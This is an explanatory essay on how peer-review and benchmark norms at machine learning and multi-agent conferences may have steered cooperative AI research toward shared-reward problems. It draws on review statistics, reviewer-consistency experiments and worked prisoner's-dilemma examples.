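# How Conference Publishing Norms Have Shaped Cooperative AI Research

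## Cooperative AI and the conferences that publish it

Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems and the people who use them reach joint gains, which are outcomes that leave everyone involved better off than if each acted alone. The problems it studies include self-driving cars competing for the same gap in traffic and software agents bargaining for different owners. Researchers publish most of this work at computer science conferences, where other researchers review each paper and decide whether to accept it. Every conference has venue norms, which are written rules or shared expectations about what makes a paper publishable. For example, reviewers at one conference may look for experiments on a familiar set of tasks, while reviewers at another may look for a complete proof. The written rules are easy to find, but their effect on the research is much harder to establish. Much of the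 evidence for it comes from the histories of particular papers and events, with little measurement.

### The 2020 agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's agenda under that name. It defines Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to "help individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". Allan Dafoe was then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and most of his co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They prepared the paper for a workshop, and it led to a $15 million foundation, according to GovAI's summary of the agenda, which has the same title.

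The definition takes the parties' preferences as given, which separates the field from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine pursue what its owner intends. An email assistant that ignores its owner's wishes has an alignment problem, but two assistants that follow their owners' wishes may still be unable to agree on a meeting time, which is a cooperation problem.

Dafoe and colleagues group the necessary skills under four capabilities and illustrate each with road traffic. Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do, often from what they want and believe. For example, a car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication lets a car idling in a narrow car park show the drivers behind that it is waiting for a space. Commitment is the ability to make promises that others can rely on. A driver may open a gap for a car that needs to cross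 several lanes, but only if that car will not stop halfway. Institutions are the rules and conventions that govern these interactions, such as which side of the road people drive on and congestion charges.

The four capabilities plausibly call for different kinds of evidence. An experimenter can measure how well an agent predicts its partner, but the claim that a commitment device works against every possible opponent needs a proof. Evaluating a congestion charge may require data from a real city. A conference that favours one kind of evidence could therefore favour one part of the agenda without anyone intending it.

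Much of the cooperative AI agenda was already old in 2020. Dafoe and colleagues trace multi-agent systems research, the study of how several autonomous programs interact, from simulations in the 1970s and 1980s, through work on auctions, negotiation and disaster response in the 1990s and early 2000s, to agents that learn to communicate and collaborate. They credit Sarit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study agents whose interests partly conflict as well as agents that share a goal. They added what they called a "bet" that scattered research communities, which already had their own conferences, would make more progress with a common vocabulary and a common problem.

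### Shared and mixed interests

In a common-payoff setting, also called fully cooperative, all agents receive the same reward. Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, meet head-on in a corridor, and each can step to its own left or right. If both step left or both step right, they pass; otherwise they collide. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B steps left | B steps right |
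|---|---|---|
| **A steps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A steps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two robots with no reason to deceive each other can still fail if they trained separately and picked up opposite habits.

A mixed-motive setting is one in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use:

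| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. A therefore gets 0.5 more by defecting in either case. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 0, though each would have gotten 1 if both had cooperated.

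Commitment changes the result. If B can bind itself to cooperate exactly when A does, A gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Repetition can change the result too. If the two play indefinitely, each may value a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now, and cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. Steady cooperation is then worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d), while a defector gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting whenever d is at least one third.

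Methods are also easier to score in the corridor than in the dilemma. In the corridor, researchers can rank any two methods by the shared reward. In the dilemma, an agent that always defects earns the most when its partner is trusting, but the pair then gets a total of 1 when they could have had 2. Against another defector, the agent scores 0. Researchers can rank methods by the sum of the two payoffs, but they then have to defend that choice.

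Before 2020, machine learning researchers gave much of their attention to games with no room for cooperation, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure this by using keywords to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of game studied, then counting citations. Work on pure conflict received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, against 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Keywords are a rough proxy, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, and the figures compare whole fields, so they cannot show that any conference caused the difference. Dafoe and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In a two-player game of pure conflict, the strategy that guards best against the worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. These properties would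 have attracted researchers under any publishing system.

### How a paper gets published

In computer science, the finished product of research is often a conference paper rather than a journal article, as it is in many other fields. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) call conferences a "terminal publication venue" in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. In *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, Vrettas and Sanderson examined the Australian government's 2010 list of publications for assessing research. Computer science accounted for 1,489 of the 1,952 conferences listed, or 76%, but only 4% of the journals. Engineering had 236 conferences and 1,462 journals. The difference between the two fields may be somewhat exaggerated, since computer scientists seem to have listed their weaker conferences more freely than engineers did.

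Vrettas and Sanderson compared citations for about 300,000 computer science papers from 2007 to 2011. Papers from a small group of elite conferences had the highest average of any type of publication, but conference papers as a whole were cited no more on average than journal papers. If publishing norms do steer research, those of a few elite conferences should matter most.

The process from submission to decision is similar at most large conferences. At NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, it takes between four and five months. *Call For Papers 2026* lists 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the decision date. The handbook for the main track (NeurIPS, 2026) allows nine pages of main text and requires authors to hide their names. Authors also choose a contribution type. NeurIPS (2026) expects most to pick "General", and the alternatives include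 "Theory" and "Negative Results". Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret its criteria differently for each.

Reviewers first bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair, a senior reviewer who weighs a paper's reviews, then tells the authors which criticisms matter most. The authors reply in writing but may not submit a revised paper. After further discussion, the area chair recommends a decision and goes through it with a senior area chair, who takes it to the programme chairs. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers tell area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". They also planned forums where area chairs would define the core standards of their own subfields before the submission deadline,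 which amounts to writing down venue norms.

Kim and colleagues report that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of them, with 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs. NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of 21,575 main-track papers in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Roughly three in four papers fail at each attempt, and their authors can revise them and try another conference. ICML also requires qualified authors to serve as reviewers, so many reviewers apply the same norms that their own papers have to meet.

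A paper in a conference's formal proceedings is an archival publication, and its authors normally cannot submit it to another conference. NeurIPS also forbids authors to have a paper under review at two archival venues at once. Non-archival workshops, whose papers may still be published elsewhere later, are exempt. Graepel, Amodei and colleagues invited papers on those terms in *Cooperative AI*, the call for the 2020 workshop. An author can therefore try out an idea at several workshops but has to choose one archival venue for the finished result.

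### Where the work appears

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are the main machine learning conferences. The topic list in the NeurIPS 2026 call for papers has 21 headings, but none for multi-agent research. The closest is probably "Decision-making, reinforcement learning, and control". The list is open-ended, so multi-agent papers can still be submitted.

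The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) both cover all of AI. AAAI's 2027 meeting has separate submission areas for multiagent systems and for game theory.

AAMAS is the specialist conference on agents and their interactions. Its *Main Track* call for 2026 lists eleven areas, with topics that include negotiation, norms, trust and reputation, all close to the 2020 agenda. AAMAS is much smaller than ICML. *The 25th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS 2026)* (Papadopoulos, 2025) reports 1,455 full submissions, around 50% more than the previous record.

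EC, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference on economics and computation, publishes theory, data analysis and applications on topics from auctions to voting. Smaller theory conferences in related areas include TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge). *Proceedings Twentieth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* (Bjorndahl, 2025) includes papers on subjects such as "cheap talk", messages that the sender loses nothing by sending.

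Workshops are short, focused meetings that usually take place alongside a larger conference. Organizers must compete to hold one. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals.

### Four routes from a norm to a field

If a conference publishes few papers on mixed-motive problems, its norms could have contributed in four ways, each of which would leave a different kind of evidence.

Reviewers may be more likely to reject certain kinds of finished papers. If so, acceptance rates would differ between mixed-motive and common-payoff papers of similar quality, and reviews would include objections to the type of evidence. NeurIPS acknowledges a general problem of this sort when it advises area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". The people who run the process wrote this advice, but they give no figures and don't mention cooperation. Rejected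 papers are also hard to study because NeurIPS makes them public only if their authors agree.

Experiments would be stronger evidence, and conferences do run them. At ICML 2026, the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a strict or a looser policy on using language models in reviewing. Kim and colleagues found a negligible difference in acceptance rates between the two policies (27.0% and 26.5%). A conference could test its guidance on proofs or benchmarks in the same way.

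Norms may also change what authors attempt. A doctoral student who expects reviewers to demand results on a standard benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scores that researchers use to compare methods, may drop a project on bargaining before writing a paper. Grudin's *Technology, Conferences and Community* recounts a related complaint from computer scientists in 2009 that the focus on conferences had led to short-term research driven by deadlines. Acceptance rates are a poor guide to this effect. If only the strongest bargaining papers are submitted, they may be accepted as often as other papers, and the conference will look impartial.

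Interviews with authors would help show whether fear of reviewers has held back proofs and negative results. The contribution types that NeurIPS introduced in 2026 provide another test. If fear was a cause, NeurIPS submissions of proofs and negative results should rise over the next few years, and faster than at conferences that didn't change their rules.

Sorting between venues is easier to document, because organisers have built procedures for it. AAMAS has a track for relevant papers that AAAI has rejected, provided that no reviewer scored them below "weak reject". ACM EC's organisers, in their 2026 *Call for Contributions*, ask authors to name other venues where they might have sent the paper, and use the answers to find reviewers who regularly publish there. Sorting changes who reads the research on a question, though not necessarily how much of it is done. Someone who follows only NeurIPS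 could mistake a topic that has moved to AAMAS for one that nobody studies. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to count papers across all the venues and follow individual manuscripts from one to the next.

The slowest way publishing norms shape the field is by changing who works in it. An economist who needs journal articles for promotion has little reason to submit to a conference if publication there rules out a journal later. For that reason, ACM EC lets authors publish a one-page abstract of an accepted paper instead of the full text, and TARK's *Call for Papers* offers economists a similar option. These rules are good evidence that organisers saw a barrier, but not of how many economists came once it was lowered. Measuring that would require authors' disciplines before and after the change, and a record of whether newcomers whose first paper was rejected submitted again.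 Even then, grants and job openings also bring people into a field, and it would be hard to separate their effect from that of a publication rule using career records alone.

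## How reviewers' expectations become acceptance decisions

Researchers have measured several of the steps between submission and decision, mostly at NeurIPS and ICLR, but not separately for papers on cooperation. Their figures show how much a bias against such papers could affect decisions, but not whether one exists.

### The paper reviewers expect

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes the typical machine learning conference paper as one that takes an established problem or proposes a new one, presents an algorithm or an analysis, and reports experiments. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that overworked reviewers fall back on a "check-list" and reward formulaic papers over more ambitious ones that don't fit the template. They wrote for a debate workshop at ICML, took some of their bad examples from their own papers, and called their account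 of the causes speculation. They based that account on their experience in the field, not on a count of papers or reviews.

The template they describe allows for plenty of mathematics. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper because they tend to convince reviewers of its technical depth. Steinhardt admitted publishing a theoretical discussion that had little to do with the algorithm in the same paper. They also cite the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the method was meant for, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. If Lipton and Steinhardt are right, a theorem can help an experimental paper with reviewers even when it adds little. Reviewers may still reject a paper that offers only a theorem, as a paper on commitment or bargaining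 might.

In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) examined 121 papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS) that proposed methods for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Of these, 99% tested the method on real-world data and 55% compared it with a state-of-the-art competitor, but only 32% gave confidence intervals and 3% made a formal statistical comparison. Experiments were close to compulsory for this kind of paper, but careful statistical analysis was not. We can't tell from these figures whether NeurIPS rejected papers without experiments, because the study covered only published papers and excluded purely theoretical ones.

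Lipton and Steinhardt wanted higher standards but acknowledged some objections. A field may make more progress with a fast, untidy literature than with a careful one. Their example is a breakthrough paper on image classification that combined several techniques without testing each separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the results were so important that waiting for the extra experiments might not have been worth it. Strict standards could also discourage unusual ideas, and in economics they can make publishing a single paper take years.

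A more basic objection is that research communities may have good reasons to hold different standards. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this view partly correct. Theorists and engineers make different kinds of claims, so it would be odd to demand the same evidence from both. On this view, a conference can judge a proof about bargaining differently from an experiment and still be fair, as long as the proof reaches reviewers who know how to judge it.

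### Choosing the reviewers

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all use bidding to help assign reviewers. A reviewer who bids on papers about multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, may know that subject well but have little practice checking proofs about equilibria. A paper on cooperation that combines the two could easily be assigned to such a reviewer.

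ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, matched papers to reviewers without bidding in 2023. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons. In a large subject area a reviewer may have to look through hundreds of papers, many reviewers don't answer in time, and groups of researchers can collude by bidding for each other's work. The usual alternative is software that compares a paper with each reviewer's past publications. However, in a survey that ACL cited when it announced its plans, authors, reviewers and area chairs ranked the software's score as the least important factor in a match. In the same survey, 54% of reviewers said they had been sent papers that were in the right area but on subjects that didn't interest them.

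The organisers therefore asked authors to declare their paper's type of contribution. The eleven options included theory, reproduction studies, surveys and position papers, as well as the mainstream engineering experiments. Reviewers listed the types they were willing to review, and a program looked for the best overall match on contribution type, subject and language. About 85% of the 12,606 reviews came from someone who had listed the paper's type. When a reviewer had not listed it, area chairs saw a warning so they could check the review for prejudice against that kind of work.

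Papers with unusual types of contribution were at a disadvantage before 2023. Xu and colleagues summarise the later analysis by Rogers and colleagues, which found that the disadvantage had gone and that the remaining difference favoured work outside the mainstream. This is encouraging evidence that a conference can correct such a bias by changing which reviewers read which papers. But ACL applied the new matching to the whole conference and changed its review form in the same year, so there is no comparison group to show which change mattered.

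Matching also didn't stop reviewers from relying on shortcuts such as "not novel", "too simple" or "not SOTA" (state of the art). ACL let authors report faulty reviews, and they complained about 12.9% of all reviews. They reported 678 reviews for using these kinds of shortcuts and 152 for not fitting the paper's type of contribution. Authors have an interest in complaining, and the organisers thought many of the complaints were not fully justified. But if the proportions are roughly right, shortcuts were a more common problem than confusion about the type of paper under review.

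### What the 2026 instructions ask for

NeurIPS is the only one of the three main machine learning conferences that makes an explicit exception for proofs. Its 2026 reviewing guidelines state that "a theory paper shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments", and add that a new algorithm in such a paper need not outperform the best applied methods. NeurIPS asks reviewers to focus on whether the proofs are correct and the assumptions appropriate. It also counts a new mathematical definition or framework as a significant result, which should help papers that try to define cooperation or commitment precisely. However, reviewers must judge assumptions partly by the norms of the existing literature, and a theorem about learning agents who bargain belongs to at least two literatures. An economist might consider perfect rationality a routine assumption, while a machine learning researcher would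 object to it.

The exception applies only if the authors choose "Theory" as their contribution type, and nobody can change the type after submission. The choice could be awkward for an impossibility theorem, such as a proof that no bargaining procedure has some set of desirable properties, because NeurIPS's example of "Negative Results" is a 2017 paper on the impossibility of satisfying several fairness criteria at once. But a paper in that category has to be surprising as well as correct and important, so a solid but unsurprising theorem would probably do better under "Theory". An experiment in which two learning agents end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma would have trouble as a negative result, since game theory already predicts that outcome.

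Two other types could suit parts of the cooperative AI agenda. "Concept & Feasibility" is for ideas too large to validate in one paper. A design for a new institution among AI agents might qualify, though NeurIPS still expects high originality and strong support for every claim. "Use-Inspired" papers must start from the existing needs of people outside the NeurIPS community. A study of congestion charges in a real city could meet that condition, unlike an invented game about sharing a road.

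ICML's main track has no contribution types. ICML asks reviewers whether the claims have good support, "e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results", so a proof ought to be enough. The wording of the overall scores is less clear. A 5 out of 6 requires "good-to-excellent evaluation", a 4 is for a paper with weaknesses such as "limited evaluation", and "weak evaluation" is one reason to give a 2. In machine learning, evaluation usually means experiments, so a reviewer could follow the instructions and still mark down a purely theoretical paper, although a careful one would see that the form allows for proofs.

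ICLR leaves reviewers to work out what a paper is for. It lists a new theoretical finding among the possible aims and adds that "different objectives will require different considerations as to potential value and impact". It also tells them that failing to beat the best existing method is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. They may ask for extra experiments, but only limited ones that test results already in the paper.

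ICLR's guide includes a real review from an earlier conference as a model. The paper proposed a reinforcement learning method and contained both proofs and experiments. The reviewer questions several steps in the proofs, then asks for results in more test environments, an experiment on one of the method's settings, and a comparison of running times. These are sensible requests for a paper that claims its method performs better. But a new reviewer who learned from this example might conclude that good reviewers ask for more experiments.

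Instructions to reviewers are weak evidence of how reviewers behave. The NeurIPS exception suggests that the organisers thought some reviewers were penalising theory papers for having no experiments, but it doesn't show how often this happened or whether the new wording has stopped it.

### From scores to a decision

Rogers and colleagues explain that chairs at ACL decide case by case, considering the reviews, quotas and editorial priorities as well as the scores. ACL 2023 split the overall recommendation into separate scores for soundness and excitement. Authors can clear up a misunderstanding about soundness in their reply, but they have little chance of persuading a reviewer that a research programme is interesting. Venue norms can affect both scores. A reviewer who believes that every claim needs an experiment will mark a proof down for soundness, and one who finds bargaining theory dull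 will mark a paper on it down for excitement.

At ICLR, area chairs can meet reviewers online to discuss borderline papers. Senior area chairs then try to keep decisions consistent across area chairs, and ICLR expects them to take the most difficult cases to the programme chairs.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the same score leads to the same decision in different subjects. They collected the average reviewer score and the decision for 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026, and used software to group the papers into topics by title and abstract. Among the 146 topics with enough papers to compare, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of representing three-dimensional scenes. The overall rate was 30.4%.

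Some topics may simply attract better papers, so Xu and colleagues checked whether topic still helped to predict the decision once they took the score into account. Their baseline model was

log-odds of acceptance = α + β × score + γ × year,

and they compared it with a model that had an extra term for each topic. Extra terms always improve the fit a little. With 277 of them, chance alone would raise the usual measure of fit by about 277 points on average. The actual rise was 341.2, which chance would produce about five times in a thousand, or 18 times in a thousand after a correction for papers that belong to several topics. A stricter version counted each paper once and let the effect of the score vary from year to year. The rise was then 180.4, where chance would give about 146, and the probability of a result that large was 2.8%. This is decent evidence that topic matters beyond the score,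 though it is not overwhelming.

The contrast is sharpest among papers with an average score near 5.0 out of 10. ICLR accepted an average of 52.6% of these papers in the five topics with the highest acceptance rates at that score, and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this gap exaggerates the usual difference. They picked the two ends of a list of 55 topics, and some topics will be at an end by luck. Combining six years of data probably widens the gap too. Reviewers gave much lower scores in 2026 than in 2025. In one group of fast-growing topics, the median score fell from 5.46 to 4.29, while the conference's overall acceptance rate fell only from 32.2% to 28.5%. A 5.0 was therefore a much better score in 2026, and a topic with most of its papers in that year would have a high acceptance rate at 5.0 for that reason alone.

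In 2026, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at a score near 5.0 was 6.18 percentage points. Chance accounts for a good deal of even this gap. If two topics each had 80 papers with that score and a true acceptance rate of 50%, their observed rates would still differ by more than 5 points about half the time. The typical gap is therefore weak evidence of different treatment, and the case for a topic effect depends mainly on the statistical tests that use all the topics together.

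Xu and colleagues tested three simple explanations for the pattern, and none accounted for it. If reviewers in some areas were harsher or used a narrower range of scores, putting every area on the same scale should have removed the differences in acceptance, but 79% of the spread remained. Topics with higher bars did not have more confident reviewers. If growth mainly brought in weak papers, acceptance rates should have fallen faster in areas that grew quickly, but they did not. More complicated versions of all three explanations are still possible, and area chairs may also have had good reasons that the scores don't capture.

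The topics for which Xu and colleagues list yearly acceptance rates include a few that are close to cooperative AI or to theory, but not multi-agent learning or game theory:

| Topic at ICLR | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Bandits | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Gradient descent | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| Whole conference | 32.2% | 28.5% |

Bandits are problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Research on bandits and gradient descent includes a lot of theory, and both topics did slightly better than average. This is some evidence against the idea that ICLR reviewers dislike proofs, but it is weak, since each topic mixes theoretical and experimental papers.

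The study does not show that reviewers undervalue theory, because it sorts papers by subject rather than by type of evidence and has no independent measure of their quality. It also covers only ICLR. Xu and colleagues tried to repeat it for NeurIPS in 2024, but few rejected authors had made their reviews public. The public records included about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones, so the sample was too unbalanced to use.

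The 2026 decisions also came from an unusual year. After a malicious user disrupted the process, ICLR (2026) had to change how area chairs worked and gave them much more time. The organisers still found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years.

### Chance and shared taste

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014, programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

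The organisers repeated the test in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found much the same result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%), compared with about 35% if both had picked papers at random at the same acceptance rate. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. Many were close calls: in 48% of the responses to a follow-up survey, the area chair or senior area chair described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions.

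Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

In the 2014 data, the variance was 1.28 for reviewers' shared view of a paper, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once scores are corrected for leniency, the shared view accounts for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation, and personal opinion accounts for the rest.

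Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any prejudice the reviewers have in common. If every reviewer took a point off any paper without an experiment, the model would count the deduction as lower objective quality, and two committees of such reviewers would agree to reject those papers. The duplicate reviews can therefore reveal disagreement among NeurIPS reviewers, but not a norm that nearly all of them accept.

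For the same reason, some inconsistency between reviewers may be useful. Cortes and Lawrence point out that it can prevent a conference from always rejecting the same type of paper. An unusual paper on cooperation has a better chance of acceptance if one committee in four likes that sort of work than if every committee has the same mild objection to it.

They also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Reviewers seem to have recognised weak papers but been unable to rank good ones. Citations are a poor measure of a paper's worth, especially for comparing fields of different sizes, but the result fits the duplicate reviews. Once a paper is good enough to be a serious candidate, its quality may not decide the outcome, which leaves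 more room for taste and for norms about evidence.

### Trying again

Resubmitting a rejected paper can make up for some bad luck, but it can also enlarge a small, persistent disadvantage. In an invented example, two papers are equally good, but the first has a 30% chance of acceptance at each attempt because reviewers like its kind of evidence, while the second has a 20% chance because they expect something else. If the attempts are independent, a paper with chance p at each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of being accepted at least once in n attempts.

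| Attempts | 30% chance each time | 20% chance each time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 2 | 51% | 36% | 15 points |
| 3 | 66% | 49% | 17 points |
| 6 | 88% | 74% | 14 points |

After three attempts, the first paper has probably been accepted, while the second is still slightly more likely than not to be unpublished. The gap shrinks again with further attempts, but three attempts already take more than a year at the pace of NeurIPS, and few doctoral students can wait longer. Resubmitting until acceptance would take an average of 3.3 attempts for the first paper and 5 for the second.

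Real papers don't have a fixed chance of acceptance. Authors revise them, which should improve their prospects, although Rogers and colleagues found no sign that resubmitted papers did better than new ones at ACL. Of the 4,559 papers submitted directly to the conference, 754 were resubmissions. Authors could attach their earlier reviews, but only 243 papers included them, and the organisers inferred that most authors preferred to start afresh. Rejected papers will also be weaker on average than the full set of submissions. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee would have accepted 14.9% of the papers the first rejected, compared with 22.7% of all papers in the test.

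Authors may also give up at different rates. In a 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors, the median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, while the actual rate was about 26%. Authors this optimistic may take a rejection as a judgment on the whole project. If researchers drop bargaining papers after one rejection but submit more conventional papers up to three times, the chances of acceptance in the example become 20% and 66%, and most of the gap comes from the researchers' own decisions.

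The calculation also assumes that the authors keep facing the same norms, but they could send the paper to a different kind of conference. If the second paper has a 20% chance at a machine learning conference and, after a rejection there, a 35% chance at a specialist conference, its probability of acceptance within two attempts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.65, or 48%. That is about the same as after three attempts at the first kind of conference. Moves like this are common. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, and Beygelzimer and colleagues report that more than a third of that year's rejected papers eventually appeared in other high-quality venues.

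## Benchmarks at machine learning conferences and the pull towards shared rewards

A paper that proposes a new learning method usually has to show that it beats earlier methods on a benchmark its reviewers already know. This is reasonable, because reviewers seldom have time to run an author's code and can rarely tell from a description how well a method will work. Written rules can require less, as ICLR's do, but even critics of current practice take the comparison for granted. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing every new method against at least the best published method of the same kind.

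This norm favours problems where it is obvious what "better" means, which is true of cooperation problems with a shared reward but generally not of mixed-motive problems.

### One reward, one ranking

In a common-payoff task, the whole team receives a reward r at each step. The quality of a trained team is its expected total reward,

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each method therefore gets a single score, as in the corridor example.

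The best-known benchmark of this kind is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), introduced in 2019, which uses small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in program. The enemy doesn't learn, so it is effectively an obstacle. The learners share one reward, and papers usually report the percentage of battles the team wins.

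The main alternative to SMAC is the multi-agent particle environment (MPE), in which dots move around a plane. In its "spread" task, several dots must cover several landmarks without colliding. MPE also has tasks with opponents.

Many methods depend on the shared reward too. When a team wins, it is hard to tell which agents deserve the credit. Value decomposition deals with this by learning a value Qᵢ for each agent's actions and combining these into a value for the team. The simplest version, VDN (value decomposition network), adds them up:

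Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

QMIX also allows other combinations, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) describes value decomposition as the most common line of development for new cooperative methods. Two software agents bargaining for different owners have no team value to divide, so much of this work does not apply to them.

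In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning seemed to be "naturally reorienting towards games of pure common interest". Their examples included the card game Hanabi and the video game Overcooked, in which players share a kitchen. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case" that avoids much harder problems. It adds that games of pure conflict are easy to benchmark, since researchers only have to check whether the AI beat its opponent. Fully cooperative games are also easy to score, and mixed-motive games fall between these two kinds.

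Neither work shows that reviewers caused the shift. Shared rewards have other attractions, including simpler mathematics and practical uses. A company that runs warehouse robots wants them all to pursue the same goal, and so does a search-and-rescue team. Benchmarks plausibly contributed to the shift because they suit shared-reward problems well, but nobody has measured their influence.

### Scores that depend on the partner

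In the prisoner's dilemma, which strategy scores highest can depend on the mix of partners. Suppose researchers test three strategies over ten rounds, with the same payoffs as before: 1 each if both players cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and 1.5 for a lone defector whose partner gets −0.5. One strategy always cooperates and one always defects. The third, a copier, cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. The table gives the total payoff of the strategy in each row.

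| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| **Defector** | 15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Copier** | 10 | −0.5 | 10 |

When partners are split equally among the three types, the copier has the highest average (6.5), followed by the defector (5.5) and the cooperator (5). If 80% of partners are cooperators and 10% are of each other type, the defector comes first with 12.15, against 8.95 for the copier and 8.5 for the cooperator. If the three are ranked by the pair's combined payoff instead, the cooperator comes first and the defector last in both populations, even though the cooperator is the easiest to exploit.

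In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) found the same difficulty with real learning methods. They compared 17 strategies in a negotiation game where two players divide a pool of goods. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the individual items differently and don't know each other's values. If they reach no deal within ten rounds, both get nothing.

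Li and Wellman scored each strategy in several ways, including its average payoff against all the strategies. They also worked out an equilibrium mix of the 17 strategies, in which no player could gain by switching. A strategy's regret is how much a player loses by using it against that mix instead of the best available reply. They also multiplied the two players' payoffs in games against the same mix, which gives a high number only if both players do well.

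| Strategy | Average payoff | Regret (lower is better) | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 6.16 | 0.002 | 44.0 |
| MAPPO | 5.60 | 0.72 | 32.8 |
| FCP | 5.80 | 1.12 | 38.7 |
| Tough | 4.02 | 1.80 | 6.6 |
| Soft | 3.77 | 3.19 | 27.0 |

The simple rule Tough never accepts an offer and always demands the most for itself, while Soft accepts every offer. Tough earns more for its owner, but the product is four times as high for Soft. Among the learning methods, MAPPO trains against itself and FCP trains against a varied population of partners. MAPPO has lower regret, but FCP does better on the other two measures. A paper proposing either method could therefore report a win over the other, depending on which measure it used.

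However, the strongest method did very well on all three measures. Mixed-motive research can therefore produce clear winners, but a paper with a smaller improvement would have to persuade reviewers that it had used the right measure.

The comparison also takes far more computation. Li and Wellman trained each method ten times to allow for chance, which gave them 170 versions to test. With a shared reward, they could have scored each version by itself. Instead, they simulated 20,000 games for each of the 170 × 170, or 28,900, possible pairings.

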